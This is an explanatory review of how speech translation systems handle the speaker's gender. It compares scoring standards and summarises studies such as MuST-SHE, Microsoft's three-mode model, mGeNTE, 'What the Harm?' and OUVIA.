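Using declared gender lets speakers decide how others refer to them. A transgender woman with a deep voice should get feminine forms, and researchers can ask her which forms she wants. But her answer isn't in the recording. If a system receives only "I am a teacher" in a voice that sounds male, it can't determine that the speaker is a woman. If it uses masculine forms, the test counts an error that no system could reliably avoid without more information. The score fairly measures how often people get the wrong forms, but it can understate how well a system uses the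 evidence it has.

The perceived voice is available in every recording and requires nothing from the user. For most women, following it is much better than defaulting to masculine forms, and Fucci and colleagues found that the systems that encode gender best are also the most accurate for women. However, the errors affect a few groups: some transgender people, children, and people with conditions that alter the voice, such as Reinke's edema, a swelling of the vocal folds that deepens it. The result is always wrong for non-binary speakers who want neither masculine nor feminine forms.

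Suppose 1,000 people each say one sentence about themselves, and listeners would misjudge the gender of 20 of them. A system that always chooses the gender listeners hear would score 98% against declared gender but get all 20 of those people wrong. If the test instead treated the gender listeners hear as correct, the system would score 100% and those errors would not show up. Conti and colleagues object to inferring gender from the voice at all, because it risks equating gender with sex.

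If users can choose their gendered forms in a setting, the system doesn't need to guess, and they can use different forms for different audiences. A transgender woman who hasn't come out at work might choose masculine forms for a call with colleagues and feminine forms with friends. But a setting is useless to somebody who never sees it, such as a guest speaking into a hotel clerk's phone or a lecturer whose talk someone else subtitles. If the system uses masculine forms by default, women have to change the setting and men don't. And a setting with only two options gives some non-binary people no acceptable choice.

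Neutral wording requires no information about the speaker and misgenders nobody. Instead of "sono nata a Mumbai", a system could write "la mia città natale è Mumbai" ("my home town is Mumbai"). But many speakers want a gendered form. A woman who would say "sono nata" may not want a translation that hides her gender, and a transgender woman may care a great deal about the feminine ending. Neutral sentences can also sound stiff or shift the meaning slightly, as the "home town" version does for someone who was born in Mumbai but grew up elsewhere.

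The table shows how each standard would score "sono nata" for five imaginary speakers.

| Speaker | Declared gender | Perceived voice | User's setting | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a voice heard as female, no setting | Right | Right | No answer | Wrong |
| Woman with a voice heard as male, setting feminine | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Transgender woman with a voice heard as male, setting masculine at work | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
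| Boy with a voice heard as female, no setting | Wrong | Right | No answer | Wrong |
| Non-binary person who wants neither form, voice heard as female, setting neutral | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

For a test, declared gender is the best of the four answer keys, provided that speakers can also say they want neither form. A product needs a different approach because it often has no information about the speaker. It could follow a gender setting where one exists and otherwise use neutral wording, if it could produce that reliably.

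### The labels in MuST-SHE

MuST-SHE comes closest to the declared-gender standard, since Gaido and colleagues took the speaker labels from the pronouns in TED profiles. Someone who accepts "she" in English probably wants the participle "nata" in Italian, but nobody asked the speakers to confirm this. A public profile is also weaker evidence than a direct answer, since someone else may have written it and it may be out of date. And a label with only two values can't record that a speaker uses both "she" and "they", or wants different forms in different languages.

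Scoring MuST-SHE by the gender a listener hears in each speaker's voice would give almost the same results as scoring it by the speaker's pronouns, because very few of its speakers have voices that would mislead a listener about their gender.

### When the tag and the voice disagree

Researchers gave translation systems the speaker's gender before direct speech translation was common. Gaido and colleagues describe text systems from 2018 that received a "male" or "female" tag before each sentence, and one from 2019 that inserted a phrase such as "she said".

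In 2020 they adapted the tag to direct speech translation and compared it with their specialised models, one for women and one for men. They had almost no recordings of people whose voices conflict with their gender, so they simulated the conflict by giving every speaker the opposite gender's tag or sending the recording to the opposite gender's model. A translation counted as correct if it followed the gender they had supplied. The table shows gender accuracy for Italian.

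| System | Feminine, female voice (%) | Feminine, male voice (%) | Masculine, male voice (%) | Masculine, female voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a tag | 69.8 | 45.8 | 63.7 | 38.2 |
| Two specialised models | 79.8 | 64.6 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

When the voice conflicted with the tag, the single model produced the wrong gender more often than the right one. It evidently combined the two cues, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs the system to ignore their voice.

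Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised models rely only on the gender supplied. The results support this for masculine forms, but accuracy on feminine forms was 15 points lower with male voices than with female ones, and 20 points lower in French. The men and women spoke different sentences, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a transgender woman with a male-sounding voice who chooses the feminine model might still get masculine forms for about a third of the scorable words.

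### Microsoft's three modes

The Microsoft system described by Bansal and colleagues tests both the voice and the user's setting. Its original version had inherited a masculine default from machine-translated training data. Other models also defaulted to masculine forms. On the same Spanish test, Canary, a speech model from Nvidia, used feminine forms for 10.8% of women's words, and SeamlessM4T did so for 2.5%.

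To correct the default, the team had GPT-4 write a masculine and a feminine version of each of two million translations, a small share of the training data, changing only the words about the speaker. They then trained two new models. One always follows the voice. The other has three modes:

- In automatic mode, it chooses forms from the voice.
- In masculine mode, it uses masculine forms for the speaker, whatever the voice.
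- In feminine mode, it uses feminine forms for the speaker, whatever the voice.

A marker at the start of each output indicates the target language and the mode. The team paired recordings of both men and women with masculine translations for the masculine mode and with feminine translations for the feminine mode, so the model could learn to ignore the speaker's voice in these two modes.

| Model | Spanish feminine (%) | Spanish masculine (%) | Italian feminine (%) | Italian masculine (%) |
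|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 98.6 | 8.8 | 96.6 |
| Voice only | 87.1 | 96.9 | 84.7 | 96.1 |
| Three modes, automatic | 81.1 | 91.1 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| Three modes, gender chosen | 89.1 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

(The last row covers all speakers in the chosen form. The others cover women for feminine forms and men for masculine forms.)

Adding the two settings lowers accuracy by four to six points for people who leave the model in automatic mode. For men speaking into the Spanish system, the error rate nearly triples, from about 3% to 9%. The team suggests that the more complex training makes it harder for the model to learn directly from the voice. General translation quality barely changes.

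The drawback seems acceptable, because the voice-only model gives people no way to correct it when it misjudges their voice. A company could also avoid the drawback by running two models and using the voice-only one for people who haven't chosen a setting.

Even when a gender is chosen, roughly one scorable word in ten still has the wrong form. Some of these errors may come from the training data. In the team's best trial, GPT-4's rewriting produced the right forms for the speaker 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian.

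The published figures for the two settings combine male and female speakers. If feminine mode worked better for female voices than for male ones, as it did in the 2020 experiment, the average would hide the difference. Separate figures would show how well the setting works for the people who need it most. The model also has no neutral mode, and the team leaves bias affecting non-binary speakers to future work.

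### Neutral translations

Tests of neutral translation exist for text. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) extended one of them, GeNTE, from Italian to Spanish, German and Greek. The result, mGeNTE, is the largest natural test of this kind, with 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each language. The translation should be gendered in the half where the English gives the person's gender and neutral in the half where it doesn't, so a system can't do well by making everything neutral.

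The researchers asked five language models to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate but didn't consistently produce it. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Neutral translations are hard to score automatically. For "pensioners", one of the Italian references replaces the masculine "i pensionati" with "le persone pensionate" ("retired people"). "Pensionate" has a feminine ending only because it agrees with "persone", a feminine noun that can refer to people of any gender, so a program that checked only endings would misclassify the phrase. Translators also avoid gender in different ways. When three professional translators per language rewrote the same 200 sentences, their versions were identical only 9% to 15% of the time, so matching the words of a single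 reference would miss most good translations.

Conti and colleagues wrote in their 2025 study that annotations for non-binary alternatives "do not yet exist" for speech. Searches of research papers and the wider web also found no speech translation test that credits neutral or non-binary forms. Such a test may exist, but it is not in common use.

Some automatic scoring may penalise neutral wording. In one experiment, *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* instructs a SpeechLLM judge to give translations a low score if the speaker's gender is wrong or ambiguous. "La mia città natale è Mumbai" could lose points under that rule, although it does not misgender the speaker.

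The first-person sentences in MuST-SHE would be a better starting point for a test than recordings of mGeNTE, which wouldn't fill the gap because a sentence about pensioners should have the same translation whoever reads it. People fluent in the target language could sort the translations into masculine, feminine, neutral and mistranslated, and researchers could report the share of each. This would give credit for good neutral wording without assuming that every speaker wants it. A fuller test would also need recordings of people who have said they want neutral forms.

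### The work of correcting feminine translations

None of these scores measures how much a wrong form matters to the speaker. The best evidence on the burden of wrong forms comes from text translation. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 high-school students) to correct errors in Google Translate's translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German. One person edited each translation for a woman, and another edited it for a man.

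The table shows the average effort for 250 sentences across the study's six combinations of language, material and participants. It also shows the results for Italian translations of first-person sentences from MuST-SHE, in which the English doesn't reveal the speaker's gender.

| Measure | Average, feminine | Average, masculine | MuST-SHE, feminine | MuST-SHE, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min |
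| Sentences changed | 221 | 64 | 226 | 58 |
| Edits per 100 words | 12.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about three times as many edits (3.2 times in the paper's table, but four times in its introduction). Both versions started from the same translation, so the difference is good evidence that gender caused the extra work. The test sentences all contained gendered words, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary text.

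The researchers also estimated what a customer would pay a professional to correct the Italian translations. If the price depended on the amount of editing, correcting about 5,600 words would cost €203 in the feminine and €177 in the masculine. The prices differ because the scheme charges more above 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.9. With slightly fewer edits, the prices would have been the same. Under a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both, and the translator does the extra work without extra pay.

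Automatic scores poorly predicted editing effort. For individual sentences, the difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the difference in editing, so a small gap in a bias score doesn't mean users have little to correct.

The study doesn't measure harm from spoken misgendering, even though some of its sentences come from talks. Every participant read the translation, knew which gender it should use, and had time to fix it. Someone using live translation may have none of these advantages. Editing time reasonably measures the burden on a woman who corrects her subtitles, but it can't measure what happens when a stranger hears a transgender woman described in masculine forms.

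### Usability in conversation

In *OUVIA*, a newer study that comes closer to conversation, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) asked 174 English speakers to record requests such as a question for a pharmacist. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese text. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about it, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and rated the translation. The English speakers then learned the results and rated their satisfaction, trust, and willingness to use the translation in real life.

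The study collected 1,738 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. White Americans rated about 66% of their translations 4 or higher, compared with 49% for Black Americans and 43% for native speakers of Hindi. The groups differed more among women than among men. Adjusted for other factors, the average rating was 4.18 from white American women and 3.69 from Hindi-speaking women.

Hindi-speaking women rated their translations as less usable than Hindi-speaking men rated theirs, although the checkers had scored the women's translations higher. Misgendering probably doesn't explain the women's lower ratings, because the speakers didn't know Portuguese and so were unlikely to notice a masculine ending.

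*OUVIA* doesn't measure misgendering either. Its questions are about details such as symptoms, doses, names and times. If a woman says she is worried and the translation has the masculine "preocupado", the reader can still answer every question correctly. The answers predicted usability better than general quality scores did, so a developer might reasonably adopt this method, but would then miss this error.

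The study used participants' self-declared gender, and its groups of men and women included transgender people. The team initially offered the American participants a non-binary option but dropped it after only four people had chosen it. They also considered the category too broad for a meaningful comparison.

Researchers could adapt the method by writing requests that contain words referring to the speaker and asking the Portuguese readers which gender, if any, the translation gives the speaker. They could then tell the speakers what the readers understood and ask how much it mattered to them. Recruiting through transgender and non-binary communities, as Attanasio and colleagues recommend for future work, would include more people whose voices don't reliably indicate their gender.
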